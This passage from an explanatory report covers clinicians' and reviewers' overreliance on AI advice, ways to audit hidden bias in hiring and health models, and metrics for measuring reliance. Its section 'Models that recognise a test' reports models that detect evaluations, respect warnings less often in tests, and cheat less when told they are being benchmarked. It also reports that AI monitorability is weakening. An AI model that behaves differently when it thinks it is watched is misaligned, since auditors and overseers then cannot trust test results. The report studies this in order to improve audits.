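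Reviews of the wider literature find more benefits, but also a recurring risk that explanations increase trust without helping people spot bad advice. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found ten studies of clinicians, five of which reported that explanations increased trust. In one of the ten studies, 41 practitioners who worked with chemotherapy prescriptions were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them tell which recommendations were wrong.

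*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which examined explanations or displays of the model's uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported that these features made the model easier to understand and improved accuracy, while 22 found that some formats took more mental effort or caused overreliance. Some studies reported both benefits and problems. Better average accuracy does not rule out overreliance, because an explanation may simply persuade people to follow a mostly accurate model more often.

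*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations with a model deliberately biased against women. Participants saw ten loan applicants at a time and judged whether each would repay on time. The model predicted timely repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. One version of the model used gender directly. The other used the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

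The chart helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the university. In both versions, people who saw the chart agreed more with the model's biased predictions, so noticing the bias was not enough to make them correct it.

Specific warnings worked better. The researchers told participants that the model gave favourable predictions to women at less than 80% of the rate for men, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. In the proxy version, participants who learned both facts recognised the unfairness more often and made more favourable decisions about the disadvantaged group. The researchers could give this warning because they had built the bias into the model themselves. In real lending, someone first has to find the bias by other means, such as comparing outcomes or examining the model's internals.

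### Deciding first and checking cheaply

Reviewers may ignore the content of an explanation because reading it takes effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people instead form a general view of how competent the AI is and apply it to every case. In an experiment with 199 online participants, they tested ways to interrupt this habit. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with suggestions and explanations from a simulated AI. Some saw the AI's suggestions immediately, while others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

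Together, these three obstacles reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice immediately, but people still accepted wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy demanding mental work also benefited more than people who don't. An office that introduces such a design should therefore expect complaints and uneven benefits, and staff may look for ways around it.

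People who have their own opinion can still be misled by a model's advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 46 doctors' answers with and without a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with help. However, when a doctor was right without help and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time.

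The order of work may also matter less than the meal experiment suggests. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which a language model gave either the first or the second opinion on a diagnosis. Doctors did better with both arrangements than with conventional resources, but neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone. *AI Consilium* warns that a plausible second opinion can push a doctor towards a wrong decision.

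Another approach is to make the AI's answers easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. In five studies, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment for a right answer all affected overreliance. Explanations reduced overreliance in some conditions, contrary to the common finding that they make no difference.

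This approach works well for mazes because anyone can check a proposed route by following it. A list of the features behind a risk score may accurately describe how the model reached its output, but it gives the reviewer no way to tell whether the output is right. The most useful explanations of sensitive decisions probably point to evidence outside the model, such as the line in a medical record that supports a diagnosis.

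Citations to evidence also need checking. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) discusses a test by Magesh and colleagues of three legal research tools that link their answers to sources. The tools gave fabricated or unsupported information for 17% to 33% of questions. Sometimes the source was real but did not support the claim. This is harder for a lawyer to detect than a case that does not exist, because it requires reading the source closely. Asking the model to check its own citations is not a reliable alternative. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had cited were real, and it wrongly said they were.

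### Warnings from other models

A warning can also help a reviewer decide which outputs to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly dividing 72 doctors with AI training into two groups. The cases and planted errors were similar to those in the team's earlier trial, but this time both groups could consult the flawed recommendations, which came from ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families.

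Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the package helped, though the benefit could be small. The trial did not test the parts of the package separately, so the traffic light may account for all of the benefit or only some of it.

Planted errors are an easy test for such a traffic light because the researchers altered the recommendations by hand, and the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. With real errors, models trained on similar text or records may share a bias, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence that they are right.

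The worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose three other models check the first one's yes-or-no answers, and the light is green whenever at least two of them agree with it. Like the first model, each checker is wrong in 60 of group B's 200 cases. If all four models make their errors independently, the chance that at least two checkers repeat one of the first model's errors is:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

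The number of errors that get a green light then depends on how many the models share.

| Errors in group B that all four models share | First model's 60 errors that get a green light |
|---|---|
| None | about 13 |
| 30 | about 32 |
| All 60 | 60 |

If each model is wrong 5% of the time in group A and they share no errors there, fewer than one of the first model's 40 errors in that group gets a green light. If the models share a bias against group B, the warning would therefore work well for group A and badly for group B, whose members need it most.

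The evidence that models share biases is worrying. Across six models from different developers, all 22 unmentioned gender biases that Arcuschin and colleagues counted favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. The biases were small, and the finding does not show that the models erred on the same applicants. But averaging models that are biased in the same direction does not remove the bias. Models can also share a bias because they predict the same target. If three health models all predicted cost instead of illness, they would share the resulting bias, and the warning light would stay green because the models agreed.

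Warnings can also become less useful if there are too many. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a system that answers professionals' questions from a collection of reports and declines when the evidence is too weak. At first it had about 50 reports and declined 40% to 70% of questions, which users took as a sign that it was not very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users began to take a refusal as a sign that the evidence was weak. The system improved at the same time, so we can't tell how much of this change came from fewer refusals.

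### Does anyone need to understand the model?

Explanations and warnings are meant to make an opaque model safer without replacing it. Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful. If it matched the original model in every case, it could replace that model. If it matches in 90% of cases, the user can't tell which explanations belong to the other 10%. Rudin also argues that simple models are often just as accurate as opaque ones when the inputs are meaningful facts, as in predicting reoffending.

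The philosopher Alex John London argues that people do not need to understand a model before relying on it. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Medicine has also adopted treatments because of convincing theories that later proved wrong. London thinks careful evidence that a model works for a particular task is a better reason to use it than a plausible account of how it works.

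Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma take a similar view in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), arguing that people can be justified in believing a model's output if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results. Evidence that a process is reliable includes technical validation, tests of whether results hold up under different conditions, expert knowledge, and a record of past successes and failures. They add that a reliable output is not enough for a doctor to decide what to do, because treatment also depends on the patient's values and circumstances.

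Undetected bias is a serious problem for the reliability argument. The model in the worked example is right in 90% of cases overall, but in only 70% of group B's. A defender can reasonably reply that reliability has to hold for each group as well as on average, but many organisations lack the evidence to show that it does. Drug trials assign patients to treatments at random and observe what happens to them, whereas developers often test models only against old records, which contain gaps and proxies. For example, a record of accurately predicting cost would have increased confidence in the biased health risk score.

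Evidence that a model is reliable can also become outdated. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, give the example of an AI agent that checks a passport application and records that it is ready. The applicant then edits a required field, so the earlier check no longer justifies submitting the form. The same reasoning applies when a hospital starts using a model for different patients or when a developer updates the model, whereas aspirin's chemical composition stays the same between the trial and the pharmacy.

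Readable models have weaknesses too. Amsterdam's Smart Check was relatively easy to understand but still biased in its pilot. A simple formula that predicted medical costs would also have had the wrong target. People who read a model can recognize a proxy only if they know what the feature stands for. In the lending experiment by Goyal and colleagues, people could see that the university had influenced a prediction and still miss the bias against women.

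Still, an expert can question a readable model before it harms anyone, while a record of outcomes takes time to build up. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest when a readable model is about as accurate as an opaque one. UNSW Business School reports similar advice from Xin, Huang and Hooker. Rudin's argument is less helpful to a hospital that wants to summarise patients' notes, because the hospital has to rely on tests of reliability or do without a model.

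Two accounts published in 2026 address when someone is justified in relying on a particular output. In one, Karnatak and colleagues argue that a system must not only be accurate on average but also communicate its limits, let users inspect and challenge its claims, and avoid giving people's knowledge less weight because of who they are. They say that strength in one of these areas cannot make up for failure in another. In their example, telling recruiters that a résumé-ranking model responds to names would make the bias visible, but the model would still rank the applicants unfairly. Nobody has yet turned these principles into a tested standard, so an organisation would have to decide for itself how much of each is enough.

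*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a "reliance certificate" for cases with no known right answer. It tests whether a language model gives the same recommendation when someone repeats the question, rewords it, adds detail to the situation or extends it to related situations. Recommendations that passed more of these tests also tended to get more agreement among people, significantly so for six of seven models. But the certificate measures how stable a recommendation is, so a model that always underrates group B could pass every test, unless one of the tests happened to change the feature that triggers the bias.

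Alglave and Cousot prove a more general limit. A check can correctly accept or reject every case only if cases that give it the same information call for the same decision. Suppose two patients have identical records and risk scores, but one is much sicker because of an illness that nobody tested for. A check that uses only the records and the score can't approve one patient's score and reject the other's, however well it explains the model. A doctor who examines both patients can, because the examination provides information that the model never had.

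## How can hidden bias be found?

A reviewer with a single file rarely has enough information to recognise a biased output. An audit can reveal patterns of bias by comparing many cases. What auditors can find depends on their access. Some see only the model's outputs, some also have records of what later happened to the people concerned, and a few can examine the numbers inside the model.

### With outputs only

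In a paired test, the auditor gives a model two inputs that differ in one feature, such as a name, and compares the outputs. Anyone who can use the model can do this without knowing the right answer to any case. To test a model that screens job applications, an auditor would:

1. collect real résumés and the instructions that the employer gives the model;
2. make two copies of each résumé and change one feature, for example by giving one copy a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans;
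3. check that the copies do not differ in any other way;
4. run each copy through the model several times;
5. count the pairs in which the decision differs, and in which direction.

Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the model invites both candidates 400 times, neither 540 times, only the White candidate 40 times and only the Black candidate 20 times. The interview rates are 44% for White candidates and 42% for Black candidates. The evidence of bias is in the 60 pairs where the decisions differ. If race made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favor either candidate, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen just over 1% of the time.

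Some decisions would differ even if the two copies were identical, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. This can't be seen in a single run. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

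These figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little for reading a résumé. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports significant progress on the questions over six months. But a job applicant or claimant usually gets only one try, so inconsistency can determine who gets a job or a benefit.

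Repeated runs also show whether a group's errors fall on the same people each time. In the worked example, the model is right for 70% of the 200 people in group B. It might get the same 60 people wrong every time, or each person might have a 30% chance of a wrong answer on any run. One run gives about the same accuracy either way. After five runs, the model would have been right every time for 140 people in the first situation and for only about 34 in the second. People whom the model wrongly refuses could get a different answer by reapplying only in the second situation.

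Some models agree with almost anything, so auditors who ask whether a model agrees with a statement must allow for this. Guey and colleagues paired each statement with its reverse, scored answers from +2 for strong agreement to −2 for strong disagreement, and flipped the sign for the reversed statement. A model that agrees equally with both then averages zero. A model that refuses to answer also averages zero, so they counted refusals and other neutral answers separately. Auditing software can also misclassify answers. The team had to correct its scores after finding that its software had recorded 4.92% of the responses as neutral when they were disagreements written in Russian, Arabic, Bengali or French.

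A model could pass a paired test by choosing at random, so an auditor also needs to know whether it can recognise the better candidate. Castleman and colleagues created résumé pairs with a known right answer. They listed a job advertisement's required and preferred qualifications and generated a résumé that met exactly the required ones. They then removed some required qualifications to make a weaker résumé, or added preferred ones to make a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96% of these pairs, but many models did not reach 95%.

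An employer can repeat this with its own latest job advertisements, which no model will have seen in training. However, language models write the résumés and can introduce errors. The researchers read a sample of 80 pairs and found minor errors in four, so some of the pairs they did not read were probably flawed too.

### Why realistic prompts matter

Researchers running early paired tests of language models found that an instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025) show in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that this result depended on how artificial the tests were.

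The researchers first repeated the earlier kind of test, using short prompts and four different instructions against bias. In four models that anyone can download, the interview rates of Black and White candidates differed by less than about 2 percentage points. The researchers then kept the same instructions but added details that an employer's prompt might contain, including the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. In one model, Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. With a description of Meta, gaps of 6 to 9 points also appeared in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever the added details produced a bias, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

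Small changes to the prompt had effects that an employer could hardly have predicted. The gap in the three commercial models disappeared when the models had to reason before answering yes or no. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates, although this test used an older Claude model in place of Sonnet 4, which had rejected almost everyone. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the gaps were about as large after they removed it.

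Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender as a factor in the models' reasoning. The researchers also examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed when only the candidate's apparent race or gender did. None of its reasoning traces cited either as a factor, a worse result than in the studies of unfaithful traces described earlier.

The experiment was still simpler than real hiring. The résumés all came from information technology, most prompts lacked a detailed job description, and the tests covered only two racial groups and two genders. The models are also old, so the gaps may be larger, smaller or reversed in current ones. But the result is a strong reason to audit a model with the exact prompt the employer uses. A rejected applicant such as Derek Mobley would have to go through a court to get that prompt, which the employer already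 has.

### With outcomes

A paired test can't detect a model that applies the same wrong standard to everyone. It would have missed the bias in the health risk score, because changing the race in a patient's file would have left the score the same.

If the auditor knows the right answer for each case, they can calculate each group's false positive and false negative rates. Because of selective labels, the records may not contain the right answers. In that case, independent experts can decide a sample of cases without seeing the model's advice. This takes time, so the auditor needs to know how large the sample must be.

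The size depends on how small a gap the auditor wants to detect. A common standard is 5% significance and 80% power. This means a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. If the model's accuracy is p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, the number of cases needed from each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

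The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. For accuracies of 95% and 90%, the calculation is:

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

An auditor who draws cases at random has to continue until the sample includes 430 cases from the smaller group. If that group makes up 20% of all cases, the auditor needs about 430 / 0.20 = 2,150 cases in total.

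| Accuracy in the two groups | Cases needed from each group | Random cases if the smaller group is 20% of the total | Random cases if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 70% | about 33 | about 165 | about 1,650 |
| 95% and 90% | about 430 | about 2,150 | about 21,500 |
| 95% and 93% | about 2,200 | about 11,000 | about 110,000 |

The random totals are somewhat higher than necessary, because the larger group's extra cases make the estimate of accuracy for that group more certain. Allowing for this reduces 2,150 to about 1,600 and 21,500 to about 14,300. If the office knows which group each person belongs to, it can review far fewer cases by choosing 430 from each group. At half an hour per case, this would take experts 430 hours. Reviewing the original random totals would take 1,075 hours for a group that makes up 20% of cases, or 10,750 hours for one that makes up 2%.

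The first row of the table gives an example, a gap of 25 points. A gap that large is easy to find once somebody establishes the right answers and sorts them by group, so an office that misses it for years probably hasn't checked for it.

Comparing false negatives takes far more cases, because only people with the condition count. Suppose a model detects an illness in 95% of sick patients in one group and 90% in another. To find this gap, a hospital needs about 430 sick patients from each group. If 5% of patients have the illness, the hospital must sample about 8,600 patients from the smaller group, or about 43,000 patients at random if that group makes up 20% of the total.

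Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if the model has no bias. Lowering the significance level to 0.25% for each comparison brings the overall chance back to about 5%, but each group then needs about 820 cases instead of about 430.

An audit can find no errors even when a model makes them regularly, especially if it checks few cases. Suppose an auditor checks 100 of group B's cases and the model is right in all of them. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is still 5% when p is about 3%. More generally, zero errors in n cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. A random sample of 1,500 cases contains only about 30 people from a group that makes up 2% of the population, so even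 if the model is right in all 30, its error rate for that group could be as high as 10%.

### With the model's internals

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to predict a fact such as an applicant's race from these activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers edit the activations and check whether the model's decisions change.

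Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of the downloadable models. For race, they ran the model on artificial prompts about Black and White people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages gave them a direction that tracks race. They scaled this direction and found the midpoint between the two groups along it. While the model was judging real résumés, they moved every activation to that midpoint:

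v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, v·u measures how far v lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 3 and the other −1, the midpoint is 1, so activations at 2.5 and −2 both move to 1. The edit leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged, which ideally includes information about experience and skills. The researchers did the same for gender and applied both edits in every layer.

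The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 1 percentage point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all. It also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. In the tests where the models had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

The edit also helped to explain a bias. In one test, the researchers left out names and added membership of a college's alumni network to each résumé. The models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit, which was derived from explicit signs of race in other texts, reduced this preference. That is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college, rather than responding only to reputation or other differences between the colleges.

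An edit like this is possible only if the auditor knows which concept to look for and has access to the model's internals, which commercial developers rarely give customers. Even then, more complex traces of the concept could survive, as in the chest X-ray experiment. The edit also cannot correct a wrong target, such as predicting cost instead of illness.

### Do auditors need more than outputs?

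Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only query a model will miss serious problems, because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Auditors with access to the model's internals can search for failures more directly and learn more about their causes. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see how developers built the model, including its training data and internal test results, and propose legal and technical safeguards to prevent leaks.

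One reply is that outputs are what harm people, and outsiders can test them without the owner's permission. The hiring study partly supports this, because Karvonen and Marks discovered the bias from outputs and needed the model's internals only to explain and reduce it. The health score study depended on knowing the model's target and the patients' illnesses. For finding bias, then, access to targets and outcomes probably matters more than access to a model's internals.

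This reply supports using outputs to prove that bias exists, but it is much less convincing when a model passes the test, because a change as small as adding a company's name to the prompt could reveal a bias that the auditor missed. An owner who wants to rely on a clean result in a sensitive application therefore has good reason to give auditors more access.

### Groups, records and versions that an audit misses

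Most of these tests require the auditor to name a group or feature in advance. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 combinations, and few organisations could find 430 people for each. Automated searches like the one by Arcuschin and colleagues can suggest features that people would not think of, such as the tone of a loan application. A search through many features will turn up coincidences, so the auditor has to test any suspicious pattern on new cases.

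Even when an auditor knows which group to examine, the office may not record who belongs to it. The Dutch benefits scandal shows why people might not want an office to hold such data. The auditor can estimate membership from a proxy such as surname or postcode, but mistakes in the estimate make the gap between the groups look smaller. Suppose the proxy is right for 90% of people in each group of the worked example, and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

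| | People | Model right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy says group A | 720 from A, 20 from B | 698 | 94.3% |
| Proxy says group B | 80 from A, 180 from B | 202 | 77.7% |

Even with a fairly good proxy, the apparent gap is 16.6 points instead of 25, about a third too small. Paired tests avoid this problem because the auditor decides which name or other sign to put in each file.

An audit can also become outdated when the developer updates the model. In the worked example, an update lowered group B's accuracy from 70% to 60%. By the same formula as before, detecting that drop would take about 350 group B cases for each version. A buyer therefore needs to know when the developer changes the model and to repeat the group tests each time.

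### Models that recognise a test

An audit is useful only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. A points-based risk score does, because it does the same calculation each time. Language models may not, because they are getting better at telling tests from real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent or artificial data and obstacles that seem designed to test them. A test that worked on one generation of models may stop working on the next.

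Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen on whether six models respected warnings. The researchers compared a test with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Even so, the models respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test than in real use.

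The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain this. They respected warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about doing so, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately, so some of the gap between test and real-world results may reflect other differences. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore useful for comparing models, even though it was misleading about how often each would misbehave.

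A model can also look better than it is when it suspects it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an online post that its author calls very tentative, describes a test that gives models an opportunity to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line stating that this was a benchmark. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

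A model's awareness that it is being tested may not show in its output, so Anthropic also looks for signs of it in the model's internals. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs it could connect to a specific choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the models' behaviour, so readers can't tell whether to adjust the audit results up or down.

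None of this work measured bias between groups of people, but the same problem could affect a paired test. A model that detects signs of a discrimination test might suppress a bias it would show in real use, or overcorrect and show a bias it otherwise would not. Karvonen and Marks did not test whether their models recognised the simpler prompts as artificial, so it is unclear whether this contributed to their results.

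Hidden bias may become harder to find. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, say that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. The institute's warning mainly concerns AI agents that carry out long tasks, but auditors of hiring or benefits models rely on some of the same evidence, such as reasoning traces.

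An office can reduce the risk that the model recognizes a test by running it silently on real cases as they arrive and recording its advice without showing it to decision-makers. The model receives the same inputs as it would in use, and its advice can't influence the decisions that the office later uses to check it. The auditor can also run a paired test by changing one feature in copies of these case files. Paired tests are harder to make realistic for a model that looks things up in other systems, because the auditor may have to simulate those systems' replies. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that inconsistencies in simulated replies can reveal a test even when the conversation is real. The auditor has fewer chances to make this mistake with a model that only reads a claimant's file and writes a recommendation.

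## How is reliance measured?

An audit can establish how often a model is wrong, but an office also needs to know how its reviewers respond to wrong advice. The easiest figure to collect is the agreement fraction, the share of all decisions that match the model's. Eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported it. The agreement fraction is a poor measure of reliance because people can agree with a model without being influenced by it.

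In the worked example, reviewers who don't see the model's advice are right in 80% of group B's cases, and the model is right in 70%. Suppose the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the model's. Both are then right in 56% of cases and both wrong in 6%. Each case has only two possible answers, so they agree 62% of the time. In group A, where the model is more accurate, they agree 77% of the time. These reviewers never saw the model's advice, but a manager comparing the two agreement rates might conclude that they distrust its advice about group B.

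### Deciding twice

To tell whether a model's advice influenced people or they would have given the same answer anyway, most researchers ask them to decide before and after seeing the advice. This two-step task comes from older research on how people take advice from each other, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). Researchers use it to calculate the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the model's answer. But the switch fraction doesn't distinguish between switches that correct a mistake and switches that introduce one.

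*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two rates, one for cases where the advice is right and one for cases where it is wrong. Among cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switches to the right answer. Among cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps the right answer. Both rates would be 1 if people always told good advice from bad.

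For 1,000 group B cases, the calculation might look like this.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | What the reviewers do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 560 | Keep their answer |
| Wrong | Right | 140 | Switch to the right answer in 98 |
| Right | Wrong | 240 | Keep the right answer in 96 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | Keep their answer |

relative AI reliance = 98 / 140 = 0.70

relative self-reliance = 96 / 240 = 0.40

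These reviewers switch to the model's answer in 242 of the 380 disagreements. They correct 98 mistakes but give up 144 right answers, so they finish with 754 right answers, down from 800. A second team could also switch 242 times, but in all 140 cases where the advice was right and only 102 where it was wrong. That team would finish with 838 right answers, although both teams would have a switch fraction of 64% and agree with the model in 86% of cases.

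The two rates leave out the 620 cases in which the advice matched the reviewer's first answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell whether a person who never changed their answer was relying on the model or on themselves. The exclusion is reasonable, but it makes overreliance look less common. If overreliance means ending up with the model's wrong answer for any reason, it occurs in 204 of the 300 cases with wrong advice, or 68%. With the matching cases excluded, it occurs in 144 of 240, or 60%. The more often reviewers and the model make the same mistakes, for instance because of a shared prejudice, the more errors the exclusion leaves out.

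The office should also calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately for each group, because the pooled figures would mostly describe how reviewers treat different people. In the office's usual mix of 1,000 cases, 84% of the cases that count towards relative AI reliance come from group A, where the model is usually right. Group B makes up only a fifth of the caseload but supplies 60% of the cases that count towards relative self-reliance.

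It would also need many cases. A reviewer who handles 100 cases from the usual mix will meet only about eight in which their first answer is right and the advice is wrong, which is too few to judge one person.

### When the model has an obvious bias

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) used the rates to study a biased model. In the study, 46 people without medical training diagnosed 120 fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue. Participants gave a first answer from a list of symptoms, saw the model's diagnosis and could then change their answer.

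Each participant worked with two models. The researchers had trained one on equal numbers of patients with each disease and the other on data in which about 90% of patients had dengue. This class imbalance made the second model diagnose dengue too often. It was right for 95% of the patients in its training data but only 73% of those in a balanced test set, while the balanced model was right for 83% and 82%, respectively. For the experiment, the researchers selected 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each model, so both gave equally accurate advice.

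| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.58 | 0.75 |

With the unbalanced model, people mostly kept their own answers, even when they were wrong and the model was right. Von Felten and colleagues think that some participants noticed the model's systematic error and stopped relying on it. A simpler reason may be that the instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe, which gave participants good grounds to reject a dengue diagnosis even when it was scored as correct.

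The two rates don't measure which wrong answer people switch to, so they can't show that the errors lean towards one disease. They therefore miss harm that the biased model did beyond wasting its good advice. Advice from the balanced model lowered the odds that a participant would choose dengue over a cold by about 21%. Advice from the biased model raised those odds by about 58%, making them twice as high as the balanced model's pattern would predict.

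Participants also chose dengue more often as they worked through the unbalanced model's cases, even before they saw its advice on each patient. The two-step task treats the first answer as the person's own judgement, so once a model has influenced how people approach new cases, the rates don't include that part of its effect.

### How a first answer changes the task

Asking people to answer before they see advice can itself change how they use it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings immediately, and eight had to record their own first.

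| | Advice shown immediately | First answer required |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice followed it less, whether it was right or wrong. They revised only 5% of the findings on which they and the AI initially disagreed. The differences in the table are small and the study had few participants, but the results fit a concern that Schemmer and colleagues raise about their own method. Someone who has already worked through a case is better prepared to spot bad advice, but may also be reluctant to abandon their first answer. Two-step experiments therefore probably understate overreliance in offices where people see the advice from the start.

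The order made less difference in the trial described earlier in which a language model gave doctors a first or second opinion. *From Tool to Teammate* reports average scores of 85% when the AI's opinion came first and 82% when it came second, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

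Researchers can avoid asking for a first answer by giving a random half of participants no advice, as in the Spanish study of family doctors and an AI assistant. Comparing the two halves shows how much the advice changes the group's decisions, but not which people changed their minds. Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting each first answer from the decisions of people who worked without AI, but this gives only an approximation.

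The two rates also don't account for how confident people were. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their first answer from 1 to 5. When the AI disagreed, they adopted its answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. The result comes from only 27 people and 206 decisions, but it suggests that relative AI reliance may be low partly because people feel confident about the task.

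### Sensitivity and the evidence threshold

Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure how advice changes the kind of mistake people make. The theory was developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal among noise, but it applies to any yes-or-no decision. The hit rate H is the share of true yes cases in which the person says yes. The false alarm rate F, which earlier sections called the false positive rate, is the share of true no cases in which the person says yes.

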